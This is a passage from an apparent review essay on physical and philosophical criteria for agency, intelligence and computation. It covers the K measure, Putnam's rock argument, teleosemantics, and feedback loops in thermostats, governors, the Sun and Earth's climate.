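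The choice of problem space matters even more in their other case, flatworms that lose their heads in a barium solution and grow new, barium-tolerant ones within 37 days. About 2,700 of the worm's 138,026 known coding sequences, loosely its genes, change their activity. Chis-Ciure and Levin assume that tolerance requires a particular combination of ten of these changes, and that in a blind search each of 100,000 stem cells tries one combination every 30 hours. Trying every combination would take about 6 × 10²⁷ seconds, which gives a K of about 21. They call this estimate conservative, but it depends heavily on the number ten. The same calculation with other assumptions gives:

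| Genes that must change | Chosen from | K |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 138,026 | 38.4 |
| 10 | 2,700 | 21.3 |
| 5 | 2,700 | 8.6 |
| 3 | 2,700 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 2,700 | 0.1 |

If only two genes had to change, the worm would do little better than chance. K would also fall if many different combinations worked. So the worm's score of 21 and the amoeba's score of 2 don't show that the worm is more intelligent.

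Chis-Ciure and Levin accept that K changes with the problem space, and argue that the measure's advantage is that it makes researchers state their assumptions. It also works better for comparing two systems on the same problem, because the blind search cancels out:

K₁ − K₂ = log₁₀(cost to system 2 / cost to system 1)

This is a reliable comparison, but it only shows which system solves the problem at lower cost.

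K also presupposes a goal. The mutant bacterium that swims away from food scores below zero if its goal is food, and above zero if its goal is a place without food. Even a rock rolling into a valley scores above zero if its goal is the bottom, because it gets there much faster than a random walk would. One can avoid crediting the rock with intelligence by including gravity in the problem space, so that the blind search rolls downhill too. But the amoeba's response to chemicals is also a physical process, and the formula for K does not determine which processes belong to the problem and which to the system solving it.

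### Three classes of information processing

The hierarchy proposed by Kagan and colleagues needs no goal, because it classifies systems by how they turn an input I into an output R:

- **Class I:** R = αI + noise. The gain α may change over time, but not because of the input.
- **Class II:** R = T[I] + noise. The transformation T can include memory, but its rule is fixed.
- **Class III:** Rₜ = Tₜ[Iₜ] + noise, with Tₜ₊₁ = G(Tₜ, Rₜ). Each output can change the rule that the system applies to the next input.

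They consider Class III necessary for agency. To illustrate the classes, they simulated a thermostat, a memristor (an electronic component whose resistance depends on past voltages) and a memristor that slowly adjusts its own sensitivity. They plotted each system's output against a regularly varying input. The thermostat produced two straight lines, one for each setting of its switch. The ordinary memristor traced the same loop in every cycle, because its output depended on earlier inputs as well as the present one. The adjusting memristor's loop gradually moved, which they interpret as a change in its rule.

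However, a clock operates the switch in the simulated thermostat, whatever the input. The simulation therefore leaves out the feedback that makes a thermostat a control system. A real on/off thermostat doesn't fit Class I. Kagan and colleagues say that one can work out a Class I system's input from its output, apart from noise, but one can't work out the exact temperature from the fact that a heater is on. A thermostat that switches on at 20 °C and off at 22 °C also needs memory, since at 21 °C the heater may be on or off. These features belong to Class II, where Kagan and colleagues put the "bang-bang" thermostat. Their two classifications seem to come from two models of the same kind of device. This is awkward for them, because they reject accounts in which agency depends on an observer's frame of reference.

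Whether a system is in Class II or Class III also depends on how it is described. A thermostat might lower its set point slightly whenever the heater has been on for a long time. It is in Class III if the set point is part of its rule, because the rule then changes, but in Class II if the set point is a number in memory that a fixed rule combines with the temperature. One can redescribe any Class III system as Class II by treating T as part of its memory and G as part of a fixed rule. Kagan and colleagues count the ordinary memristor's resistance as memory and the other memristor's sensitivity as part of its rule, although fixed equations govern both.

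They could tell the two apart by how fast they change, since the sensitivity changes much more slowly than the resistance. That difference is physical, but someone would have to decide how slow a change must be to count as a change of rule. In a short recording, a slowly changing memory could look like a changing rule.

The condition may also exclude less than it seems to. One of the paper's Class II examples is an RC low-pass filter, a simple circuit whose output lags behind its input. The same equation describes how a small rock's temperature lags behind the air's, so the rock belongs in Class II, above the on/off thermostat. If heating cracks the rock and changes how it conducts heat, the rock also fits the wording of Class III. The condition could still be necessary, but identifying agents would depend mostly on other conditions.

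### Can a physical measure leave out the task?

The hierarchy avoids specifying a task, but it doesn't measure how well a system does anything. Fagan (2026), in *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence*, offers a measure of performance in purely physical terms:

χ = W/I

W is the work that a system's interventions cause in its environment, beyond what would have happened without them. I is the amount of information the system processes irreversibly, for example by erasing a memory. A small action that sets off a large effect can therefore score highly. By this measure, a falling rock that started an avalanche could be more intelligent than an engineer who spent a year designing a bridge. Fagan also defines a second version that counts only work towards "externally specified goals". This would exclude the avalanche unless it was one of those goals, but the measure would then depend on a task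 again.

Djordjevic (2026), in *Intelligence as Useful Structure*, starts from a similar problem, that hurricanes, flames and crystals create order without being intelligent. The proposed solution is to count only useful information:

C = I(M; Z | H)

M is the system's internal state, Z is the future conditions that matter for its success, and H is the raw record of what it has sensed and done. Learning efficiency is the increase in C divided by the energy the system dissipates while learning.

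In Djordjevic's example, three agents each see two random bits, of which only the first determines the right action. One agent learns to store only the first bit, another stores both, and the third stores only the second, so they have one, one and zero bits of useful information. Over eight rounds of training they erase 16, 24 and 16 bits, which makes their efficiencies about 0.063, 0.042 and 0 useful bits per bit erased. The two agents that store a single bit have the same amount of memory and use the same energy. If the second bit determined the right action instead, their efficiencies would swap, though their memories would have the same contents.

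Djordjevic accepts this and treats the goal as a parameter that physics alone does not determine. For living things, survival is an obvious choice, as in Kolchinsky and Wolpert's theory of semantic information. But if survival were the only goal, a program that solved calculus problems better than most people would get no credit for its answers unless they helped it survive.

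## Functionalist and information-based theories of mind

Most of the proposals so far ignore what an agent is made of and look at how it works. Functionalism makes the same choice about the mind. On this view, pain or belief is whatever plays a certain causal role, in whatever material. The philosopher Hilary Putnam gave the first detailed version in the 1960s, comparing minds to abstract computing machines. A "machine table" lists, for every state such a machine can be in and every input it can receive, which state comes next. The on/off thermostat that switches on at 20 °C and off at 22 °C has a short one:

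| Current state | Room at 20 °C or below | Room at 21 °C | Room at 22 °C or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | On | Off |
| Off | On | Off | Off |

The table defines "on" only as the state that changes to "off" at 22 °C and otherwise continues, without describing the wiring. According to Putnam's machine functionalism, to be in pain is likewise to be in a state with the right place in a much larger table.

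Very different devices can fit the same table. Philosophers call this multiple realisability. Horsman, Stepney and colleagues (2026), in *When does a control system compute?*, compare a digital thermostat, a metal coil that unwinds in the cold until it closes a switch, and a driver who keeps adjusting a car's heater by hand. The same kind of control diagram describes all three. Putnam thought pain was similar, since an octopus and a person may both feel it despite having very different nervous systems. *From Maps to Metabolism* reconstructs the argument as follows: minds and computing machines can both exist in many materials, and the best explanation of this is that a machine description specifies what psychological states are.

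In a machine table, the whole system is in one state at a time, whereas people believe, want and feel many things at once. David Lewis and David Armstrong's causal-role functionalism instead defines each mental state by its typical causes and effects, including its effects on other mental states. On this view, pain is the state that injury typically causes and that leads to distress and attempts to make the pain stop.

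### Which criteria are functionalist?

*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) sorts theories of consciousness by the level of description that they treat as decisive. Behaviourism looks only at which outputs follow which inputs, computational functionalism at the algorithm that produces them, and integrated information theory at the physical implementation. The criteria for agency and intelligence divide in a similar way:

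| Decisive level | Theory of mind | Criterion for agency or intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs | Behaviourism | Universal intelligence |
| Causal organisation, in any material | Functionalism | Feedback control towards an internal reference value |
| Physical implementation | Integrated information theory | Causal borders |

The 1943 definition of purpose was first stated in terms of inputs and outputs, but its defenders needed an internal reference value to account for goals that don't exist. This moved the control view towards functionalism, because the reference can be a dial setting, a number in memory or the level of a chemical, as long as it does the same job. Kenton and colleagues' test is also functionalist in spirit, because it depends on how a policy responds to changed consequences and not on what carries the policy out. The theory of causal borders is not functionalist,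 because it can classify a brain differently from a computer that emulates it.

Self-maintenance is harder to classify. A cell with an unfamiliar chemistry could still produce its own parts, so the criterion doesn't depend on particular molecules. But a simulated cell makes only simulated lipids, which can't repair the computer running the simulation. By contrast, *From cacophony to hierarchy* notes that a simulated calculator is a real calculator. A simulated thermostat is also a real thermostat if someone connects it to a real heater.

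### Putnam's rock and Searle's wall

Putnam later turned against functionalism, and argued in *Representation and Reality* (1988) that it is far too easy to realise a machine table. The argument covers any ordinary open system, meaning one that outside influences can reach, so a rock will do. Take a machine without inputs that alternates between two states, A and B, as the thermostat does if an observer records it only at every second step. The proof that a rock runs this machine from 12:00 to 12:07 has four steps:

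1. Changing radiation and gravity from outside affect the rock all the time, so its complete physical state is never the same twice.
2. Divide the seven minutes into seven stages. Let s₁ be the set of complete states that the rock passes through in the first minute, s₂ the set for the second minute, and so on.
3. Define A as "s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇", and B as "s₂ or s₄ or s₆".
4. The rock now goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A. Someone who knew its exact state and all the outside influences on it could calculate each stage from the one before, so Putnam held that A causes B and B causes A.

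The same method works for any machine without inputs, because only the sorting of the stages has to change. If running the right program were enough for a mind, every rock would have a mind. For machines with inputs and outputs, Putnam claimed only that any system that gives the right outputs for its inputs would realise every machine with that behaviour, however complicated the machine's internal states. Functionalism would then amount to behaviourism.

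John Searle argued in 1990 that a wall could count as running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules matches the program's structure. He concluded that a system computes only relative to an observer who interprets it as computing. Most philosophers of computation instead deny that such a mapping alone is enough for computation. *Does Every Physical System Compute?* explains that if it were, the claim that something computes would be trivial.

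### Chalmers's reply

Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, argues that a machine table specifies what would happen in other circumstances as well as what does happen. Putnam's mapping from a rock's states to a machine's states doesn't meet this requirement, for two reasons. If a cloud had passed over at 12:03, the rock might have entered a state that the mapping doesn't assign to any machine state. The table may also include states that don't occur on this run. If C leads to D in the table, the rock needs a state corresponding to C that would have led to one corresponding to D, and Putnam's construction doesn't provide one.

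Chalmers then shows that a rock can meet both demands if it has a clock and a dial. The clock is any part that goes through a fixed sequence of states whatever happens outside, and the dial is any part that stays at its current setting, such as a mark on the rock's surface. For example, a machine might have four states in two separate cycles, with A alternating with B, and C with D. The clock's successive states count as A, B, A, B when the dial is at 1, and as C, D, C, D when it is at 2. Every transition in the table then holds, including the unused ones. Chalmers concludes that machines without inputs have too little structure to describe a mind.

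Inputs make it harder to show that an arbitrary device runs a given program. The thermostat's "on" state has to lead to "off" at 22 °C and to "on" at 21 °C, while a clock does the same thing at both temperatures. But suppose a device has a dial, keeps a record of every input, and outputs 0 for every number it receives. It would still count as running a program that tests whether each number is prime and then outputs 0 regardless.

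Chalmers therefore requires the machine's states to have parts. Each part has its own value, occupies its own region of the physical system, and changes by a rule that can depend on the other parts. The two variables that copy each other at every step are a simple case, with the rule (x, y) → (y, x). If the left half of a rock stands for x and the right half for y, we can label their conditions so that the rock goes from (1, 0) at 12:00 to (0, 1) at 12:01. But if the left half had been in its 12:01 condition while the right half was in its 12:00 condition, the rock would have been in state (0, 0), and the rule requires that state to stay the same. Labelling the rock's conditions does not make it behave that way. A program as complex as a mind would impose vastly more such requirements.

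A system could still meet all these requirements if each part recorded the states of all the parts at every step. Chalmers thinks such a system would not truly run the program, but he leaves open what condition would exclude it. No real object keeps such records. With three parts, they would triple in size at each step and be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as large after 100 steps. Searle's wall almost certainly fails the existing conditions. An observer can still choose which of a computer's several programs to describe, but whether the computer is running each one is an objective matter.

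Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, responds that every open system goes through the same sequence of states as a given run of a program. If experience depends only on what actually happens, transitions that never occur can't make the difference between a conscious computer and a rock. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) considers this a problem even if philosophers can agree on what counts as computing. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) answers that the parts responsible for the unused transitions need not be idle. For example, a memory register that a program reads and writes at every step helps produce the actual run, and changing it would alter what came next.

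The objection has little force against theories of agency, whether or not it succeeds against theories of consciousness. Whether a thermostat controls a room's temperature depends on what it would do if the room got colder, even if the temperature stays constant all day.

### Do real causes rule out trivial cases?

Loop criteria start from physical variables and interventions, so they already include roughly what Chalmers's reply to Putnam requires, which is that a system's states would also change in the right way under other conditions. Putnam's lists group the rock's physical states so that it counts as alternating between "on" and "off", but if someone cools the rock, no source of heat comes on to oppose the change. The rock therefore fails Powers's test for control, however an observer labels its states.

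This protection still depends on which variables count. Take the two cells that each move a tenth of the way towards their average at every step. Each influences the other:

x₁′ = 0.95x₁ + 0.05x₂

x₂′ = 0.05x₁ + 0.95x₂

If we describe them by their sum S and their difference D instead, the equations become

S′ = S

D′ = 0.9D

Neither S nor D influences the other, so the second description has no loop between the parts. Both descriptions give correct predictions, including for interventions, since one can raise S without changing D by adding the same amount to both cells. Chalmers's rule that each part must have its own region favours the first description, because S and D each extend over both cells. But Chalmers admits that the rule may be too strict, since in computers with virtual memory, for instance, a value can be in different places at different times.

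Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, show what can happen without such a rule. In their example, a circuit receives two pairs of objects and determines whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. It checks each pair separately and compares the results. A second circuit also checks the first pair, but computes the final answer directly from all four objects, and no single part of it registers whether the second pair matches. That fact still follows from the first check and the final answer together, so one can redescribe the second circuit as using the first one's method.

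Geiger and colleagues discuss a theorem by Sutter and colleagues, also from 2025, that goes much further. If there is no limit on redescription, under mild conditions any large enough neural network that solves a task implements every algorithm for solving it, with the right causal relations. This resembles Putnam's result for machines with inputs and outputs, because internal organisation again doesn't matter once the behaviour is right. The theorem doesn't apply to the rock, because the rock doesn't solve the task.

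The redescriptions that the theorem relies on are extremely complicated. In a network that had learned to compare pairs, however, researchers found the expected algorithm just by rotating the space of the network's variables. Geiger and colleagues accept that a network implements an algorithm under any redescription, but they think the algorithm explains the network's behaviour only if it helps predict what the network will do with new inputs. The same standard could be applied to loop criteria, so that a loop counts only if the variables that form it still predict the system's behaviour in new conditions.

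### Is computation an objective fact?

A logic gate whose output voltage is high only when both inputs are high computes AND if a high voltage means 1, but OR if it means 0. Recent papers disagree about how much follows from this choice of interpretation. Lerchner (2026), in *The Abstraction Fallacy*, argues that computation is only a description and requires a "mapmaker", an experiencing agent who divides continuous physical processes into a finite set of meaningful states. If so, computation cannot create experience, because an experiencing agent must exist before there can be any computation.

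Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, agree that labels are arbitrary. The same series of voltages could stand for a Beethoven symphony or for stock prices. They argue that choosing a system's variables and boundary is different, because evidence can count against the choice. Interventions may not have the effects that a choice of variables predicts, whereas a label predicts nothing and so can't be wrong. Relabelling the gate's voltages turns AND into OR, but the output voltage still depends on the input voltages in the same way.

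*From Maps to Metabolism*, which Bishop co-wrote, argues that physical facts alone don't determine where a system ends or which of its states to treat as the same. Ma and Kanai accept that someone must choose the system's boundary and the possible interventions before its causal structure can determine anything else. The remaining disagreement is whether such a choice makes the result observer-relative even when experiments can show that it was a bad one.

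Horsman and colleagues would also treat a thermostat differently from Ma and Kanai. Horsman and colleagues hold that computing requires a user whose problem the computer solves. They conclude that every control system computes, including a purely mechanical steam governor, because the equipment under control acts as the user on behalf of the engineer who designed it. Ma and Kanai look for internal organisation rather than a user. A bimetallic strip that bends with the temperature has too little internal organisation, because it has only one relevant variable and so no parts that constrain one another. The strip, the heater and the room together might have more, because each affects the next.

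Papers disagree just as widely about whether a rock computes. In *Why is anything conscious?*, Bennett, Welsh and Ciaunica (2024) define computation as physical cause and effect, so by their definition a rock computes whenever it changes. *Autonomous Physical Computation* (2026) denies that a rock computes its own path, because no physical process in it preserves the steps of a calculation.

In *What does it mean for a system to compute?*, Wolpert and Korbel (2025) call the translation from physical states to a machine's states a decoding map, and show that many systems perform infinitely many computations under different maps. They suggest a practical limit on how long a computer would need to apply the map, so that the map doesn't perform the computation itself. This concern applies to Putnam's rock, because anyone who sorts its stages into A and B must already know what the machine does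 at each step, so the rock contributes nothing to the answer.

### Information and the problem of error

A theory of mind also has to explain how a physical state can be about something. In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), the philosopher Fred Dretske tried to explain this in terms of information. On his account, a signal carries the information that there is a fire, for example, only if the probability of a fire is 1, given the signal and what the receiver already knows. He then argued that a state's meaning comes from the information it carries.

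Information-based theories have difficulty accounting for false beliefs. Suppose a farmer's brain enters the same state when the farmer sees a cow or a distant horse in the dark, and cows cause 95% of the state's occurrences. If a state carries only the information that it makes certain, this one carries the information that there is a cow or a distant horse in the dark. If that is also what the state means, the farmer who takes a horse for a cow has made no mistake. Lowering the required probability to 90% would allow for the mistake, but the state would then stop meaning "cow" if the farmer moved somewhere horses caused more than 10% of its occurrences.

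Mutual information can't be used to determine whether a representation is correct. A thermometer with its scale printed upside down gives wrong readings, but they carry as much information about the temperature as correct ones would.

Geiger and colleagues list three conditions for a part of a system to represent something: the part carries information about that thing, the system uses the information, and the part can misrepresent the thing. They find the third condition hard to meet from causal structure alone. If a network gives the wrong answer for one input, we can say either that it is using the right algorithm and has misrepresented that input, or that it is perfectly following a slightly different algorithm with the wrong answer built in.

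Dretske first proposed that a state's meaning is the information it carried while the system was learning to use it. The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that learning has no clear end, and that something else, such as a distant horse, would have produced the same state during learning if it had been there. Dretske later appealed to functions. A fuel gauge's function is to indicate how much fuel is left, so it can misrepresent the amount when it sticks.

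Dretske's natural example was bacteria that contain tiny magnets. In the northern hemisphere, the magnets lead them north along the Earth's magnetic field and therefore downwards, away from the oxygen near the surface, which is toxic to them. A bar magnet held nearby can send them up into the oxygen, where they die. This looks like an error if the magnets' function is to indicate where there is less oxygen. If their function is only to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, they have worked correctly. Knowing that the magnets have a function isn't enough to decide which description to use.

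### The teleosemantic answer and Swampman

Ruth Millikan's teleosemantics, set out in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), bases a signal's meaning on evolutionary history and on how the rest of the system uses the signal. A signal means whatever condition had to hold for the parts that use it to do their job in the way that explains why selection preserved them. For example, some bacteria contain tiny magnets that steer them. Swimming where the magnets pointed helped their ancestors because there was less oxygen in that direction, so the signal means that there is less oxygen that way. It is in error when a nearby bar magnet turns the bacteria toward water with more oxygen. A signal need not be reliable. A beaver's tail slap, which makes other beavers dive for safety, means danger even if most slaps are false alarms, because diving protected beavers when there was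 danger.

This also explains what is wrong with the mutant that swims away from food. Its chemical record still means that food is increasing or decreasing, because the record helped its ancestors by tracking food. The record is accurate, and the fault lies in how the motors respond to it. A theory based on survival can imply that the swimming is bad for the mutant, but the mutant's starvation doesn't show whether its receptors produced a wrong record or its motors responded wrongly to a correct one.

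The standard objection is a thought experiment that Donald Davidson published in 1987. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp and destroys Davidson, who is standing nearby. By chance, the tree's molecules rearrange into an exact physical copy of him. This "Swampman" walks home, greets Davidson's friends and appears to write philosophy. It has no evolutionary history and has learned nothing, so on Millikan's view it has no beliefs and its heart does not have the function of pumping blood. Many people find this absurd, since Swampman would behave as intelligently as anyone. Millikan accepts the result and argues that a theory of how actual minds work doesn't have to agree with our intuitions about impossible coincidences.

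Under criteria based on present organisation, Swampman is an agent from the first moment if Davidson was, because its loops, boundaries and causal structure are the same as his. But these criteria leave out the history that could explain what a state is supposed to indicate. The self-maintenance view is a partial compromise, because Swampman begins keeping itself alive at once and can immediately fail at it.

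### What a thermostat believes and feels

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), the computer scientist John McCarthy argued that even a thermostat can believe that the room is too cold, too hot or about right, and act accordingly. He conceded that nobody needs to ascribe beliefs to a thermostat to understand it, but he thought doing so was legitimate, and he used this simple case to clarify what ascribing a belief involves. Dennett had proposed a related view in 1971, in which whether a system has beliefs depends on how well an observer can predict it by assuming that it does.

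Searle replied in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) that the study of the mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, so any theory that implies otherwise is false. He argued that real beliefs can be strong or weak, anxious or confident, and rational or superstitious, and he saw no prospect of a thermostat having any of these properties.

Geiger and colleagues' three conditions suggest a position between the two. The bend of a thermostat's metal strip carries information about the room's temperature, and the thermostat uses it. The strip can also misrepresent that temperature, for example when a nearby candle warms it. This is an error because the strip was designed to indicate the room's temperature. So a thermostat can represent something. But a belief normally combines with other beliefs to produce new ones, and the thermostat's single state has nothing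 to combine with. Searle's starting point rules out thermostat beliefs, but it gives no reason to deny a thermostat this simpler kind of representation.

Chalmers went further in *The Conscious Mind* (1996) and suggested that information has two aspects, one physical and one experiential. Where a physical system has states that differ in their effects, there might be experiences that differ in the same way. A thermostat has about three such states, for heating, cooling and doing nothing, so it might have three extremely simple experiences, without thought or a sense of self. Chalmers presented this as speculation, and argued that those who find it crazy should say exactly what a thermostat lacks.

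Bennett and colleagues agree that a thermostat processes information, but presume that there is nothing it is like to be one. In their theory, experience begins with states that attract or repel an organism because they bear on its survival, and the organism only later builds neutral categories such as "red" from those states. A thermostat distinguishes hot from cold, but neither is good or bad for it.

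## Are loops and information flow sufficient?

Critics of the claim that causal loops or information flow are enough for agency can point to corrective feedback in things few people would call agents. They can also describe two systems with identical information flow, only one of which does what it is supposed to.

### Corrective feedback without an agent

James Watt's governor keeps a steam engine running at a steady speed. The engine turns a vertical spindle that carries two heavy balls on hinged arms. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. When it slows down, the balls drop and the valve opens. Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg (2020), in *Predictions in the eye of the beholder*, give the standard equations. At a steady speed,

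cos ψ = G/k and n²ω² = g/(l cos ψ)

where ψ is the angle of the arms from the vertical, G is the load on the engine, ω is the engine's speed, g is the strength of gravity, l is the length of the arms, n is the gear ratio and k is a constant. Together these give ω² = gk/(n²lG). A load that is 20% heavier therefore slows the engine by only about 9%. In the same model, an engine with a fixed valve would keep slowing until it stopped.

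Baltieri and colleagues then derived the same behaviour by treating the governor as an agent that "predicts" a certain arm angle, "observes" the actual angle and acts to reduce the difference. They intended this as a warning that almost any system can be described this way, so such a description is poor evidence of cognition. They also noted that one could just as well treat the engine as the agent and the governor as its environment.

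Engineers built the governor for a purpose, which might explain why it seems to have one. Nobody built the Sun, but it has corrective feedback too:

1. Fusion in the core briefly releases more heat than the surface radiates away.
2. The star expands. Lifting its layers against gravity takes twice as much energy as the surplus supplies, and the rest comes from the star's own heat.
3. The core becomes cooler and less dense. If the whole star expands evenly by 1%, its temperature falls by about 1% and its density by about 3%.
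4. The rate of fusion per kilogram in a star like the Sun is roughly proportional to the density times the fourth power of the temperature, so it falls by about 7%. The surplus disappears.

The surprising step is that adding energy cools the star. For a star of ordinary gas in balance with its own gravity, the gravitational energy is negative and twice the size of the heat energy:

E(total) = E(heat) + E(gravity) = E(heat) − 2E(heat) = −E(heat)

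If the total energy rises by one joule, the thermal energy must fall by one joule while the gravitational energy rises by two. Herrmann (2024), in *The Unexpected Stability of the Sun*, compares this to gas in a cylinder under a weighted piston. Because gravity weakens with distance, the "weight" on the Sun's gas gets lighter as the gas expands. The gas therefore expands so far that it cools even while receiving heat.

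The loop also works in the other direction: a star that produces too little heat contracts and gets hotter. The loop fails in extremely dense cores, where pressure hardly depends on temperature. Extra heat there raises the temperature without causing expansion, and fusion runs out of control. The Sun's stability therefore depends on a real causal loop, which stops working if one of its links is removed.

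A slower loop steadies the Earth's climate. In UC Riverside's *Carbon's hidden superpower* (2026), the geochemist Andy Ridgwell explains that rocks weather faster as the planet gets hotter, and that weathering removes carbon dioxide from the air, which cools the planet. MIT News' *Earth can regulate its own temperature over millennia, new study finds* describes evidence for such a loop from 66 million years of temperature records. Without stabilising feedback, temperature fluctuations should keep growing over longer timescales. Constantin Arnscheidt and Daniel Rothman found that the fluctuations stopped growing at timescales of hundreds of thousands of years, which is about how long weathering should take to act. They found no stabilisation over periods longer than a million years, and think luck also helped keep the Earth habitable.

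This climate "thermostat" can overshoot, like a heater that responds too strongly. *Instability in the geological regulation of Earth's climate* reports simulations in which a massive release of carbon dioxide eventually leaves the planet too cold. Changes in the ocean's phosphorus cycle amplify the burial of organic carbon on the seafloor. This burial causes the overshoot by removing carbon dioxide faster than weathering does.

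All three systems have loops that oppose disturbances, and they would all respond to interventions. For example, raising the Earth's temperature would eventually change the carbon dioxide level, and raising the carbon dioxide level would change the temperature. Anyone who thinks corrective loops are sufficient for agency has to count the Sun and the climate as agents or explain what their loops lack.

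### Two controllers with identical information

LuValle and colleagues give a more precise objection, which concerns amounts of information. Their abstract task can be pictured as controlling the temperature of a room. The challenge, W, is that the room is about to become either too cold (W = 1) or too hot (W = 0), with equal probability. A sensor produces a reading M, the reading determines a command Q, and a machine produces a response R, either heating (R = 1) or cooling (R = 0). The controller succeeds if R = W.

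Each link makes random errors. The sensor is wrong 10% of the time, the link from reading to command fails 5% of the time, and the machine does the opposite of its command 10% of the time. The corrective controller normally commands heating when the reading is "too cold". The inverting controller is the same except that it reverses every command. The reading and command then occur together with these probabilities:

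| Reading M | Command Q | Corrective | Inverting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.475 | 0.025 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.025 | 0.475 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.025 | 0.475 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.475 | 0.025 |

The two columns contain the same four numbers in a different order. If M and Q were independent, every pair would have probability 0.25, so both controllers have the same mutual information:

2 × 0.475 log₂(0.475/0.25) + 2 × 0.025 log₂(0.025/0.25) ≈ 0.7136 bits

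The other two links don't change either, and each carries 0.5310 bits. The sensor operates before the reversal. The machine receives each command half the time with either controller, and makes the same errors in carrying it out. Setting the variables at random by hand would give the same figures, so replacing prediction with intervention does not help distinguish the controllers.

LuValle and colleagues combine the three figures into a "coupling" score. They multiply the information that passes through the controller by the sum of the information coming in and going out:

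C = 0.7136 × (0.5310 + 0.5310) ≈ 0.7579

Both controllers get this score, but they perform very differently. The corrective controller succeeds when none of the links makes an error, or when exactly two do and the errors cancel. The probability of this is

0.7695 + 0.0045 + 0.0045 + 0.0095 = 0.788

The inverting controller succeeds only in the remaining cases, with probability 0.212. This is worse than a controller that ignores its sensor and acts at random, which has a coupling of zero and succeeds half the time. Better sensors would lower the inverting controller's success rate further. If no link made errors, the corrective controller would always succeed and the inverting one would always fail, though both would have the maximum coupling of 2.

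Raising the score required for agency can't distinguish the two controllers. Measuring the complexity of their responses to interventions can't either, at least if the measure is based only on which outputs change. An intervention that changes the corrective controller's output from 0 to 1 changes the inverting controller's output from 1 to 0, and both are recorded simply as changes.

However, the task contains no complete loop, because the response never affects the next challenge. In a real room, the reversal would be easy to detect. The proportional thermostat described earlier, with a gain of 9, reduces an error of 10 degrees to 5.5 and then 3.25. If its response is reversed, the error grows from 10 to 14.5 and then 20.8. A theory that requires negative feedback can thus distinguish the two thermostats without measuring information. The controllers therefore refute theories that only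 count bits, but not theories that require corrective loops, for which the Sun is a problem.

### Why successful regulation needs information

The same paper also proves that no controller can succeed at this kind of task without information. Let ε be the probability of failure, and suppose it is less than 1/2. Then every link from the challenge to the response must carry at least

b = 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε) bits

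The proof considers an observer who sees only the response and guesses the challenge by assuming that the controller succeeded. This guess is wrong with probability ε, which limits the observer's uncertainty about the challenge, so the response must carry at least b bits about it. Because this information passes along a chain, every link must carry at least as much as arrives at the end. A controller that succeeds 78.8% of the time needs about 0.25 bits in each link, and a perfect one needs one bit.

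The theorem depends on several conditions:

- Both challenges are equally likely, and nothing in the background helps to predict which will come.
- They require different responses, so no fixed response succeeds more than half the time.
- The challenge affects the response only through the sensor and the command.
- The errors in the links are independent, and no hidden common cause connects the variables.

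Many successful organisms and devices don't meet these conditions. A tortoise's shell can protect it from a predator it hasn't noticed, because the same response works against many attacks. A timer can turn on a heater for a cold night without a sensor, because nights are predictable. LuValle and colleagues accept that their theorem doesn't cover such cases.

Under these conditions, finding enough information in every link shows that a controller could succeed, but not that it does.

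### Coupling among simple rules

To see how common coupling is, LuValle and colleagues simulated rings of 210 cells, in which a region of ten cells followed one rule and the other 200 followed another. After 64 steps they flipped single cells and recorded which others changed over the next 32 steps. They measured three things:

- X, the share of reachable cells outside the region that changed after a flip inside it
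- Y, the share of reachable cells inside that changed after a flip outside
- S, the share of reachable cells inside that still differed late in the run after a flip inside, while the experimenters kept the outside on its original course

Coupling is again S(X + Y). These figures measure how widely a disturbance spreads, so they are not directly comparable with the controllers' scores.

Of 2,000 randomly chosen pairs of rules, 1,625 had some coupling, although none had a task. The median coupling was about 0.004. When the whole ring followed rule 90, which sets each cell to the XOR of its two neighbours and regulates nothing, coupling was 0.123, about thirty times the median. But a region that repaired every flipped cell would have an S of zero and therefore no coupling, even though repair is a much better sign of regulation than a lasting disturbance.

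The results also count against the idea that an agent affects its surroundings more than they affect it. Outward influence was stronger in 725 of the pairs and inward influence in 900. The working controller's incoming and outgoing links carry equal amounts of information. A perfect controller would also have equal flows, because both would be at their maximum.

The direction of influence can even reverse when the region gets wider. A region following rule 45 in surroundings that follow rule 2 had these values:

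| Width of region | (X − Y)/(X + Y) | Stronger influence |
|---|---|---|
| 6 cells | −0.438 | Inward |
| 10 cells | −0.238 | Inward |
| 20 cells | +0.115 | Outward |

Widening the region also changed the physical system. The surroundings had 200 cells each time, so a wider region meant a longer ring with more cells following rule 45. The result shows that the direction of influence depends on the size of the region as well as the rules. The study did not test the effect of the boundary alone, which would require redrawing it within an unchanged ring.

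Averages can also suggest a two-way exchange that never happens. Suppose influence runs only out of a region in half of the starting conditions and only into it in the other half. On average, the region both affects its surroundings and responds to them, but it never does both under the same conditions. Evidence for a loop therefore has to come from individual runs.

### A faulty controller or an opposite goal?

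In 78.8% of cases, the inverting controller produces the opposite of the response that matches the challenge. If that is its goal, it is as good an agent as the corrective controller. On this reply, the counterexample shows that the amount of information doesn't determine a system's goal, but not that the inverting controller has no goal.

The reply exposes a wider problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, study how to infer people's goals from their behaviour. They describe a person as a goal together with a "planner", meaning whatever turns goals into actions. Any behaviour is compatible with any goal, given a suitable planner. In particular, a planner that pursues a goal well produces the same actions as a reversed planner with the opposite goal. Applied to the inverting controller, their argument allows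 at least three descriptions:

- Its goal is a mismatch, and it pursues this goal well.
- Its goal is a match, and it pursues this goal badly.
- It has no goal, and its wiring simply produces these commands.

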